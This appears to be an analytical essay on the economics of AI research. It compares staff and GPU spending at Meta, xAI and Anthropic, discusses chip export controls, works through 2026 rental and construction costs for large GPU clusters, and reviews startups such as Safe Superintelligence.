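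Small experiments could have caught some of these mistakes using a tiny fraction of Behemoth's compute. If this account is right, Meta lacked judgement, evaluation tools and coordination more than it lacked GPUs. But it is one outside analysis of a failure, and large runs go wrong at better-organised labs too. While preparing GPT-4.5, OpenAI's researchers thought the model was getting much better at handling unfamiliar code. They then found that some of the private code in their tests had been copied from public sources, so the model had memorised it. Data may also explain part of Meta's trouble, since Patel and colleagues say Meta, unlike its main rivals, didn't train on YouTube videos.

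Zuckerberg responded in 2025 by building a small new team. The typical offer was $200 million over four years. At $2 per GPU-hour, the annual $50 million would rent about 2,900 H100s for the whole year. Meta's managers apparently thought one exceptional researcher was worth more than 2,900 extra GPUs, at least once they already had a few hundred thousand. The offers also reflect a bidding war, and much of such pay usually comes as stock, so they don't accurately measure what a researcher adds.

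The new team has not yet returned Meta to the lead. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, so Meta's models ranked below Kimi. Meta has also lost its lead in American open-weight models to Amazon. In July, Meta was reportedly in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years (Fortune, 2026). Fifteen months may be too short to judge a rebuilt lab. Meta's compute also quadrupled during 2025, so the effect of better researchers can't be separated from that of more GPUs.

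### xAI's underused clusters

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and SpaceX acquired in 2026, was exceptionally good at getting GPUs installed. It built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. At Colossus 2, it took six months to install cooling for 200 megawatts of chips, a job that SemiAnalysis says took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months elsewhere.

Using the GPUs proved harder. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites an internal xAI memo that put utilisation, here the share of peak speed that does useful work, at about 11 percent across roughly 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low but said most competitors find it hard to exceed 40 percent. At 40 percent, about 140,000 GPUs would have done the same work. Raising utilisation to that level across all of xAI's GPUs would have added as much computing power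 as another 1.3 million GPUs at the original rate, so hiring a few dozen more good infrastructure engineers might have been an excellent investment.

Colossus 1, which SpaceX now rents to Anthropic, has more than 220,000 GPUs. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reports that SpaceX had planned to train its Grok models across three sites at once. The other two sites were more than ten miles away, and their links to Colossus 1 were too slow. Colossus 1 also had several generations of chips, and in a synchronized training run, the faster chips must wait for the slower ones.

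These problems explain why xAI couldn't use Colossus 1 for its largest runs, but not why its researchers gave up the whole site. It had about 276,000 H100-equivalents and could have run thousands of smaller experiments without any link to the other two. Perhaps the researchers had too few promising experiments to fill it, or too few engineers to run them.

Money is an equally plausible explanation. An analyst cited by Fortune (2026) estimated Grok's revenue at less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was heading for more than $40 billion and running short of compute. SpaceX was about to go public and needed to show investors some income. Renting out idle GPUs would have made sense even for a well-run research lab with few customers.

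By late 2026 Musk was telling staff that SpaceX had fallen behind in AI. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that in August he renamed an engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". A fuller summary in Chinese, *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that some engineers had to justify their GPU use every week and that Musk threatened to fire anyone who wasted GPUs. This pressure may reduce waste, but it may also discourage researchers from trying ideas that will probably fail.

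SpaceX has since tried to strengthen its staff and narrow its goals. In August it finished buying Cursor, a coding startup, for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The price is well above Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's cost, though SpaceX also acquired Cursor's products and customers. In September it closed a project on AI companions, and it moved engineers from another side project to Grok. Like Meta's models, Grok ranked below Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

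xAI, Meta's lab and Anthropic had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2024. Two years later Anthropic has the leading public model, and the other two are renting out GPUs or have discussed doing so. A difference in the number of GPUs at the start can't explain that outcome, which leaves staff, methods, data and focus. Compute may still have mattered later, because Anthropic's grew faster than that of the other two in 2025. But that growth was partly a reward for models that customers wanted to pay for.

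The two cases don't show that GPUs matter little, either. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, so the chips are clearly valuable to a lab that can use them. But much of that value comes from serving customers, and we can't tell from the price how much the same chips would add to Anthropic's research. Both cases are consistent with staff and compute being complements.

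### Export controls as a natural experiment

A lab may have few GPUs because its research went badly and nobody would fund it. Export controls avoid this reverse causation because a government limits the supply regardless of how good a lab's research is. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so one might treat Chinese labs as the group that received fewer GPUs and American labs as the comparison group.

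The comparison has serious flaws. Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud companies, so outsiders don't know how much export controls limit them in practice. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started after the controls began, so there is no record of their rate of progress without controls. Their researchers also earn less than those at American labs, and many Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

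The two groups also influence each other, which they wouldn't in a proper experiment. Chinese labs read American papers and train on the output of American models, so they benefit from American labs' GPUs. As a result, the export controls appear to slow research less than they would if each country's labs worked in isolation. Scarcity may also have changed what Chinese researchers work on. The memory savings from multi-head latent attention matter more to a lab that can't buy the best chips, but American labs can use the method too.

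Even with restricted access to chips, Chinese labs have been three or four months behind American labs on public benchmarks. The controls may still have had an effect, because without them Chinese labs might have caught up or moved ahead. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between the United States and China has grown, though not dramatically, and expects American labs' new data centres to widen it in the near term. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may also be widening.

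American export controls don't restrict Amazon's supply of chips, yet in December 2026 its Ergo model was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have wanted a cheaper model rather than the best possible one, and it may have given the project few of its GPUs. Still, access to chips was not enough to put Amazon ahead of Moonshot.

Researchers would learn more from a sudden change in the rules on chip access than from the existing rules. If a few Chinese labs gained access to many more chips while others didn't, researchers could compare how quickly each group improved before and after the change. They would need to know how many chips each lab actually used, but Epoch AI's estimates of compute by developer so far cover only American labs.

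## What one billion dollars buys against a cluster of 30,000 or 100,000 GPUs

At November 2026 prices, a startup with one billion dollars could rent 30,000 H100s for about 14 months or 100,000 for about four months, with nothing left to pay staff. If it built its own data centre instead, it could afford 11,000 to 12,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. Prices changed a lot during 2026 and will change again, so each calculation below includes its formula.

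### Renting

A year has 8,760 hours, so:

annual rent = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × 8,760

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives a price of $2.35 an hour to rent an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that price, renting 30,000 H100s costs about $620 million a year, and renting 100,000 costs about $2.1 billion.

That price was out of date by the autumn, but the newer figures differ. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks the posted prices of 75 cloud companies, gives early November medians of $3.92 an hour for H100s rented on demand and $3.26 for those reserved for a fixed period.

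The reserved price is probably the best estimate of contract prices in late 2026. In April, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put one-year H100 contracts at $2.10 to $2.70. CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, later said that its older GPUs were selling for 30 to 50 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. Raising the middle of the April range by that much gives $3.10 to $3.60.

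Large clusters may cost more than that, because Sarı's index leaves out the negotiated contracts companies usually use to rent thousands of GPUs at once. In November SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports an asking price of about $5 per GPU per hour, below a market rate of $6.53. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. At $5 an hour each, 30,000 H200s would cost $1.3 billion a year.

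Blackwell GPUs cost more per chip. Sarı's median for a reserved B300, one of the fastest in that generation, was $5.02 an hour. In June an executive at World Wide Technology, a reseller, also gave $5 an hour as an example of a one-year B300 deal in *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026). Customers who want the chips only briefly pay roughly double. The price was $10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

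| Chip and type of rental | Price per GPU-hour | 30,000 GPUs for a year | 100,000 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $0.62 billion | $2.1 billion |
| H100, reserved, November 2026 | $3.26 | $0.86 billion | $2.9 billion |
| B300, reserved, November 2026 | $5.02 | $1.3 billion | $4.4 billion |
| B300, short rental, November 2026 | $10.85 | $2.9 billion | $9.5 billion |

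Although a B300 costs more to rent, it is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. A lab that needs 30,000 H100-equivalents could therefore rent about 11,900 B300s at the reserved price for $520 million a year, compared with $860 million for 30,000 H100s. But it may not be able to get them, since cloud companies marked only 10 percent of their B300 listings as available on 5 November, versus 30 percent of their H100 listings.

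### Contract length and prepayment

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by contract length. Rentals of less than three months are often leftover capacity. Smaller labs mostly sign for one to three years. The biggest labs sign for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300s. (A GB300 is a B300 in a system that also has Nvidia's own central processors.) A startup that wants 30,000 GPUs is therefore in the part of the market where customers usually commit for five years.

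Customers who commit for longer pay less per hour. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected prices per megawatt from companies' filings and investor presentations. SemiAnalysis' figures work out at 480 GB300s per megawatt, which gives a conversion:

price per GPU-hour = annual price per megawatt ÷ (480 × 8,760)

| Contract | Annual price per megawatt | Price per GB300-hour | 30,000 GPUs for a year | 100,000 GPUs for a year |
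|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40 million | $9.50 | $2.5 billion | $8.3 billion |
| IREN, three years | $20–25 million | $4.80–5.90 | $1.3–1.6 billion | $4.2–5.2 billion |
| IREN to Nvidia, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.40 | $1.1–1.2 billion | $3.8–3.9 billion |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | $2.30 | $0.6 billion | $2.0 billion |

The hourly prices are approximate, since some of these contracts cover other chips and CoreWeave doesn't disclose exactly what power its megawatt figures count. The contracts also date from different months and are with customers of very different financial strength. Even so, the prices for short and three-year contracts are close to Sarı's and EconoTimes' figures for the B300, which come from separate data.

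A startup is unlikely to get Microsoft's price. IREN, which builds and rents out data centres, borrowed at about 7 percent to fulfil the Microsoft contract but at 9 percent to serve customers without an investment-grade credit rating. Even at Microsoft's price, a customer renting 30,000 GPUs would owe $3 billion over five years, three times the startup's budget.

Anthropic and Google can both leave their SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period, but they appear to pay very different prices. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic pays about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google $11.46.

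Suppliers also want part of the money in advance. SemiAnalysis describes a prepayment of 25 percent as typical for H100 contracts. IREN's recent customers have paid 45 to 55 percent of the GPUs' cost in advance, compared with about a third for Microsoft. IREN spent $29 million per megawatt on the Microsoft servers. At that price, the equipment for 30,000 GB300s costs $1.8 billion, so a startup would have to pay $0.8 billion to $1 billion before it ran any experiments. The prepayment counts towards later bills, but the startup can't spend that money on staff in the meantime or move it to another supplier if prices fall.

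Such payments have become an important source of money for cloud companies. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, including more than $3 billion for equipment already running.

### The shortage of 2026

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025. The price has risen since then, which SemiAnalysis attributes to AI agents, image and video generation, and the popularity of open-weight models. Memory prices also rose so quickly that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. By March 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and SemiAnalysis' staff found it hard to rent even 64 GPUs.

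The shortage lasted through the summer. In August CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that near-term capacity remained "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity*). CoreWeave had raised prices by about 25 percent in July, its finance chief said on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and it raised them another 10 percent later in the quarter. Its competitor Nebius raised its on-demand price for a B300 by 21 percent to $9.50 from 1 October, as 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports. SemiAnalysis wrote in September that GPU supply had "gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0*). Cloud companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, and SemiAnalysis may too because it helps labs find GPUs, but customers did pay the higher prices.

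SpaceX cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters by up to 35 percent in late November, and Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew its lease on the 50,000 H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The new rent was still $10 to $12 an hour, about what SpaceX's biggest customers already paid, according to Parekh. Chip shipments should grow from an estimated 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

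A startup can't be sure that its rent will fall, though. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, who was defending his company's business, said that prices were falling for rentals of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters. If he is right, a startup would pay less for GPUs to run many small experiments and more for a cluster that can train one large model.

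### Building

The cost of a data centre depends mainly on the power of its servers:

construction cost = number of GPUs × power per GPU × cost per unit of power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $44 million per megawatt. Of that $44 million, $30 million pays for the IT hardware and $14 million for the building, cooling, electrical equipment and land. At 480 GB300s per megawatt, each GPU costs about $92,000, including its share of the other hardware and the facility. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs therefore needs 62.5 megawatts and costs about $2.8 billion, while a cluster of 100,000 needs 208 megawatts and costs about $9.2 billion.

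IREN's accounts support this estimate. The company expects to spend $14 million to $16 million per megawatt on the data centre for Microsoft. Adding the $29 million for servers brings the total to $43 million to $45 million per megawatt.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the cost of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, at $35.8 billion as of June 2026. By Epoch AI's reading of SpaceX's share-sale filing, the site then had about 110,000 GB200s and 330,000 GB300s. That is about $81,000 per GPU, so 30,000 would cost $2.4 billion and 100,000 would cost $8.1 billion. The cost of Colossus 2 agrees with the typical cost per gigawatt, but Epoch AI estimated both, so this is weaker evidence than IREN's accounts.

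The same data centre costs much less per H100-equivalent than per GPU. Each GPU in Colossus 2 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Epoch AI counts the data centre as 1.11 million H100-equivalents, which works out to $32,000 each.

| Unit | Colossus 2 has | Cost of each | Cost of 30,000 | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical GPUs | 440,000 | $81,000 | $2.4 billion | $8.1 billion |
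| H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | $32,000 | $1.0 billion | $3.2 billion |

A billion dollars is enough to build a cluster of 30,000 H100-equivalents, but that cluster contains only about 12,000 Blackwell GPUs. The number of H100-equivalents is the better guide to how much a lab can do in a large training run, while the number of physical GPUs matters more for small experiments. If each experiment takes one GPU and can't make full use of it, 30,000 H100s can run 30,000 experiments at once, but 12,000 Blackwells can run only 12,000, and each may not finish much faster.

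New data centres will probably cost more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion. He seems to have meant power for the whole facility, which is typically about 1.3 times that of the IT equipment. If so, 30,000 GB300s would cost about $4.1 billion.

His figure may reflect newer hardware. Akash Network, a GPU rental marketplace, cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, costs about $7.8 million, compared with $3.99 million for a GB300 rack. It also cites a report that both will cost about 17 percent more from early 2027. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, so 30,000 GPUs take 417 racks. These cost about $1.7 billion now and would cost about $1.9 billion after the increase.

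### The annual cost of owning a cluster

To compare building with renting, one has to spread the construction cost over the life of the equipment and include the cost of the money tied up in it:

annual capital cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the annual cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. At r = 9 percent, the equipment costs 26 percent of its purchase price each year if it lasts five years, or 40 percent if it lasts three.

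Epoch AI uses this method to estimate what a large American technology company pays each year for a one-gigawatt data centre full of GB200s. The total is $8.5 million per megawatt, including electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. It rises to about $13 million if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 million if it lasts seven. At 480 GPUs per megawatt, the cost of ownership is:

| Life of the IT equipment | Cost per GPU-hour | 30,000 GPUs for a year | 100,000 GPUs for a year |
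|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $3.10 | $0.81 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $2.00 | $0.53 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Seven years | $1.70 | $0.44 billion | $1.5 billion |

Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a gigawatt of IT equipment uses about $590 million of electricity a year, only 7 percent of the total annual cost. Cheap power therefore saves an owner much less than longer-lasting chips do.

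Owning a GPU at $2 an hour is cheaper than renting one at $5, but the purchase takes years to pay off. A startup that paid $92,000 per GPU would recover that sum in just over two years by not paying rent, after allowing for electricity but not for interest or other running costs. At the rental price Microsoft pays, it would take nearly five years. Owners make large profits on shorter contracts partly because GPUs are scarce, so those profits may shrink when more chips arrive.

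Most startups would still find it hard to build their own data centre. The $2 figure assumes a company that can borrow cheaply and build at gigawatt scale, whereas a small data centre spreads its fixed costs over fewer GPUs. Cloud companies borrow against customer contracts, which a research startup doesn't have, so it would probably have to pay most of the construction cost out of its billion dollars.

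Building a cluster also takes time. SpaceX, which builds unusually quickly, began clearing land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025 and had the first 110,000 GPUs running in October. A startup that matched this speed would still spend more than a fifth of a three-year plan without its own GPUs, and sixty employees at $1 million each per year would cost about $40 million in that time.

### A three-year plan

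Suppose the startup rents its GPUs and has to make the billion last three years. It sets aside $50 million for offices, data and other costs. Each employee costs $1 million a year, an illustrative figure that includes salary, taxes and benefits. The rest pays for GPUs:

GPUs = ($950 million − staff × annual pay × years) ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760 × years)

If the startup hires sixty employees, they cost $180 million over three years and it has $770 million left. That rents about 12,500 H100s at the March price of $2.35, or 208 for each employee. If it hires 200 people instead, it has $350 million left and can rent only about 5,700 H100s, or 28 each. The smaller staff has more than seven times as many GPUs per person.

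The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Each entry gives the number of GPUs the startup can rent and, in brackets, the number per employee. Pay is $1 million per employee and the length is three years unless the row gives a different figure.

| Assumptions | 60 employees | 200 employees |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.35 | 12,500 (208) | 5,700 (28) |
| H100 at $3.26 | 9,000 (150) | 4,100 (20) |
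| B300 at $5.02 | 5,800 (97) | 2,700 (13) |
| H100 at $3.26, pay of $500,000 | 10,000 (167) | 7,600 (38) |
| H100 at $3.26, pay of $2 million | 6,900 (115) | not affordable |
| H100 at $3.26, one-year plan | 31,200 (519) | 26,300 (131) |
| H100 at $3.26, five-year plan | 4,600 (76) | not affordable |

Pay matters far more to the larger team. Doubling it to $2 million would reduce the 60-person startup's GPUs by less than a quarter, but the 200-person startup would run out of money for salaries before the three years were over. The table also shows that the shortage has left new labs with fewer GPUs for the same money. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, the 60-person startup could have had 17,200 H100s, almost twice as many as in November 2026.

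For the team of sixty, the 5,800 B300s provide more computing power than the H100s in any other three-year row. They equal about 14,700 H100s in peak speed, or 246 H100s per employee. This again assumes the startup can find a supplier at the reserved price.

With H100s at $3.26 an hour, one more employee costs as much over three years as 35 GPUs. Which is the better purchase depends on the size of the experiments. In the earlier example, each experiment took two days of staff work and 10,000 GPU-hours. At the 83 percent utilisation of Meta's larger cluster, 9,000 H100s can run about 6,500 such experiments a year, almost exactly as many as sixty people can prepare. The larger team could prepare 21,900, but its 4,100 GPUs could run only about 3,000. Its members would have to work on much smaller experiments or spend far longer planning each one.

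The economic formula in Whitfill and Wu's paper suggests a team size between the two. If staff and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, which is Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for OpenAI, the startup should spend two thirds of its $950 million on GPUs. The full budget then pays for about 106 employees and 7,400 H100s, or 70 GPUs per employee. On the same budget, a team of 60 would produce only 6 percent less research effort, and a team of 200 about 17 percent less.

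If the elasticity is near 1, the startup can therefore misjudge its headcount quite badly without losing much, but the losses grow as the elasticity falls. The formula also assumes that small labs get as much from each GPU-hour as large ones do, which isn't true of experiments that work only above a certain size. A smaller team with more GPUs is therefore the safer choice for research that needs near-frontier experiments.

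A startup with sixty employees and 150 H100s per employee would have about as much compute per person as OpenAI's staff had for research in 2024. But the startup must also use its GPUs for final training runs, and it can pursue far fewer lines of research at once. Near-frontier experiments are also larger now than they were in 2024.

Splitting the money evenly over three years may also be a mistake. In its first months a new lab has few employees and little code to run, so it can't make good use of 9,000 GPUs. It could start with a small cluster and rent more as it hires, which would also save money if prices fall in 2027. But prices could rise again, or suppliers could have no GPUs available. A startup that had waited from October 2025 to November 2026 would have paid almost twice as much per H100.

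### A large cluster for three months or a small one for three years

The team of sixty has $770 million for compute, enough to rent 5,800 B300s for three years at the reserved price. The startup could instead rent 30,000 GB300s for three months for $625 million, at CoreWeave's short-contract price of $40 million per megawatt-year, and spend the remaining $145 million on 1,100 B300s for three years. Renting 100,000 GB300s for three months would cost $2.1 billion, which the startup can't afford.

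| | Small cluster only | Large cluster for three months |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for three years | 5,800 | 1,100 |
| Extra GPUs for three months | none | 30,000 |
| Total GPU-hours | 153 million | 95 million |
| Time to complete a run of 66 million GPU-hours | 15 months | 3 months |

The large cluster suits a startup that already knows which model it wants to train. Measured by peak speed, 66 million GPU-hours on GB300s equal about 166 million on H100s. Training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, probably took between 86 million and 396 million H100-hours, so the startup could attempt a run of about that scale. The same run would occupy every GPU in the small cluster for 15 months, while other labs would release several new models.

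In return, the startup gives up almost 40 percent of its GPU-hours and most of its capacity for experiments. Outside those three months, its sixty people share 1,100 B300s, or about 18 each, compared with 97 each in the other plan. If it takes 2.8 days to get a result and choose the next experiment, the startup can complete about 390 rounds in three years but only 33 in three months. A lab that spends most of its money on the short rental therefore has to make most of its discoveries beforehand, on the 1,100 GPUs.

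Mistakes are also expensive on a large short rental. Thirty thousand GB300s cost about $6.8 million a day at the short-contract price, which is more than the combined pay of two employees over three years. ByteDance's engineers once needed eight hours to find some faulty GPUs, and the same delay on this rental would cost $2.3 million. If hardware failed as often as it did on Meta's older clusters, a job on all 30,000 GPUs would stop every 16 to 18 minutes. A startup would need experienced infrastructure engineers and well-tested software before the rental began, and it would have to test that software on a cluster many times smaller.

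A startup that is still looking for a method that works should therefore keep a small cluster for years. Once it has a method worth scaling up, it can rent a large cluster, ideally with new money from investors who have seen the results. This order is also safer financially, because an idea that fails early uses only a few thousand GPU-hours, while one that fails at the end uses up most of the budget. However, the startup has to predict from small experiments how its method will behave in a model many times larger, and it will have enough money for only one attempt at that scale.

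Both clusters are much smaller than the largest ones of late 2026. The 5,800 B300s have about 1.3 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, and the 30,000 GB300s have about 7 percent for three months. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to 1.82 million H100-equivalents by February 2027, at a total cost of $58 billion. In mid-2024, the largest data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so 30,000 GB300s would have had three quarters of its computing power.

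The startup could not afford to rent a cluster on that scale for long. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a rent of $1.25 billion a month for the older and smaller Colossus 1. At that rate, the startup's $770 million would pay for less than three weeks.

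## What startups with about a billion dollars have done

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees and no plan for a product. At least four other startups with famous founders have since raised a billion dollars or more. Most of the table's figures are from November 2026, when the forecasting company FutureSearch compared such startups in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

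| Company | Money raised | Employees | Known compute | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | about $8 billion | about 50 | no figures published | none |
| Thinking Machines Lab | over $2 billion | | at least a gigawatt planned from early 2027 | Inkling, Inkling-Small |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | about 230 | $150 million a month of rented GB300s | Beam 1.0 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | | no figures published | none |
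| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | | no figures published | none |

This section covers these five startups because some facts about them are public. Startups that closed quietly or never announced their funding are missing, so these five are probably more successful than the typical startup with similar funding. A company that publishes nothing may be failing or far ahead.

### Safe Superintelligence

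Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing until it had built one. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* pointed out that many experts expected the computing cluster this required to cost $100 billion or more, which no startup without revenue could raise. It guessed that Sutskever thought better algorithms could cut the cost of human-level AI to about $10 billion. When SSI raised its first billion dollars, Axios' *New bidding war for AI's biggest brains* predicted that the company would worry about running out of money long before it succeeded.

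Investors have so far continued to fund SSI, which raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. According to FutureSearch, Google Cloud became its main supplier of compute that same month, providing Google's own TPU chips. Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, and Gross left for Meta.

SSI has stayed very small, growing from about ten staff to about 50 while its funding grew eightfold. It has raised roughly $160 million per employee. FutureSearch reports that SSI had released no model, paper or demonstration by 26 November 2026, although rumours of a launch circulated in August and October.

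### Sutskever's argument about research compute

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how SSI could compete with labs that had far more compute. Sutskever first pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the current wave of AI research, used two GPUs. He added that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equated to about two of today's. Barnett's estimate that all the experiments in that paper would take 32 H100-hours, or 16 hours on two H100s, is consistent with this.

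He then argued that the gap in research compute is much smaller than the gap in funding. SSI had raised $3 billion and its rivals far more, but the rivals use much of their compute for inference. They also pay engineers and salespeople to support their products, and some of their researchers work on product features. SSI has none of these commitments. He said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct.

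Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, SSI's $3 billion would last six or seven months. Sutskever replied that large labs split their compute among many more projects and types of data, so each project gets less.

OpenAI's accounts allow a rough check of Sutskever's claim. If SSI spent its $3 billion evenly over three years, with 80 percent going to compute, it would spend $1 billion a year, including $800 million on compute. OpenAI spent 34 times as much in total in 2025, but its R&D compute spending of $8 billion to $10.6 billion was only 10 to 13 times SSI's. Sutskever is therefore right that leaving out products narrows the gap, in this case about threefold, but OpenAI still spent at least ten times as much on R&D compute.

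Dividing compute among many programmes might explain the rest. OpenAI has products for text, images, video and programming, so it could plausibly have 10 to 13 programmes. If it divided its R&D compute equally among them, each would have about as much as SSI. But OpenAI can move GPUs to a programme that starts to work, whereas SSI had to find a new investor to get more. SSI was also pursuing more than one idea, so it presumably had to divide its compute too.

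SSI probably had plenty of GPUs for testing individual ideas. At $2 an hour, $800 million a year would rent about 46,000 H100s. Most of the 2024 innovations in Barnett's study used at least 53,000 H100-hours each, and 46,000 H100s provide 53,000 H100-hours in little more than an hour.

Choosing among ideas is harder. Patel noted, and Sutskever agreed, that the Transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it at increasing scales. Patel then asked how SSI, with 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer. Sutskever said that a lab doing something different doesn't need the largest possible scale to prove it. That may be true of a method with a large advantage at every size, but it is less convincing for one like the Transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design was small in small models and grew with compute.

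Later in the interview he said that when experiments are ambiguous, he relies on a strong belief about how AI ought to work. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and a researcher with such a belief has a reason to keep looking for the bug. Good judgement about this saves compute, but an equally confident researcher can work on a bad idea for years.

Sutskever also conceded that more compute helps a lab build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same methods. His case therefore depends on SSI having a different method. He expected the methods of late 2025 to keep improving for a while and then stop, and he thought systems that learn like humans were 5 to 20 years away. A year later there was little sign of a slowdown. Most of METR's team had concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

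### SSI's tenfold expansion

On 27 July 2026, eight months after the interview, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin. Neither company disclosed the amount. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of "multiple billions", and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at about $5 billion. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI said that its research was now worth scaling and that the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months.

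This is consistent with what Sutskever told Patel, since he had claimed only enough compute to prove an idea, not to build the final system. It also makes sense for a startup that is still looking for a method to keep a modest cluster for two years and then raise money for a large one.

But a lab that had run short of GPUs for its experiments might have signed the same deal and described it in the same words. Nvidia says it invested after seeing SSI's unpublished research, so at least one technical outsider was satisfied. Nvidia also sells the chips, though, and according to Globes will probably recover its investment through SSI's purchases, so it could be less demanding than an investor with nothing to sell.

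The deal allows another rough estimate of SSI's earlier compute. If Nvidia's $5 billion has to cover two years of the expanded compute, that is $2.5 billion a year, and a tenth of it would cost $250 million. Adding $2 billion left over from earlier rounds raises the estimate to $350 million. If Vera Rubin systems also halve the price of a given amount of compute, SSI's old chips could have cost up to $700 million a year. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 cost between 11 and 42 times these amounts. SSI may also raise more money or get credit, so it could have started with more compute. Still, the tenfold gap calculated from its funding looks like the low end of the range.

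Even a tenfold increase in SSI's research compute may not bring it much closer to OpenAI, whose total compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025. If OpenAI's research compute grows by the same factor while SSI's grows tenfold, the gap between them will shrink by a factor of only 2.2.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 people. It raised $2 billion that year. Unlike SSI, it began selling a product within months, a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on their own data or tasks. Tinker runs the training across many GPUs, according to AiNews. Its first users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley.

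The lab started from other companies' models, so it didn't have to train its own before it could sell anything. Its staff could also study fine-tuning with little compute, but they could learn much less about pretraining this way because those companies had already chosen the models' design and most of their data.

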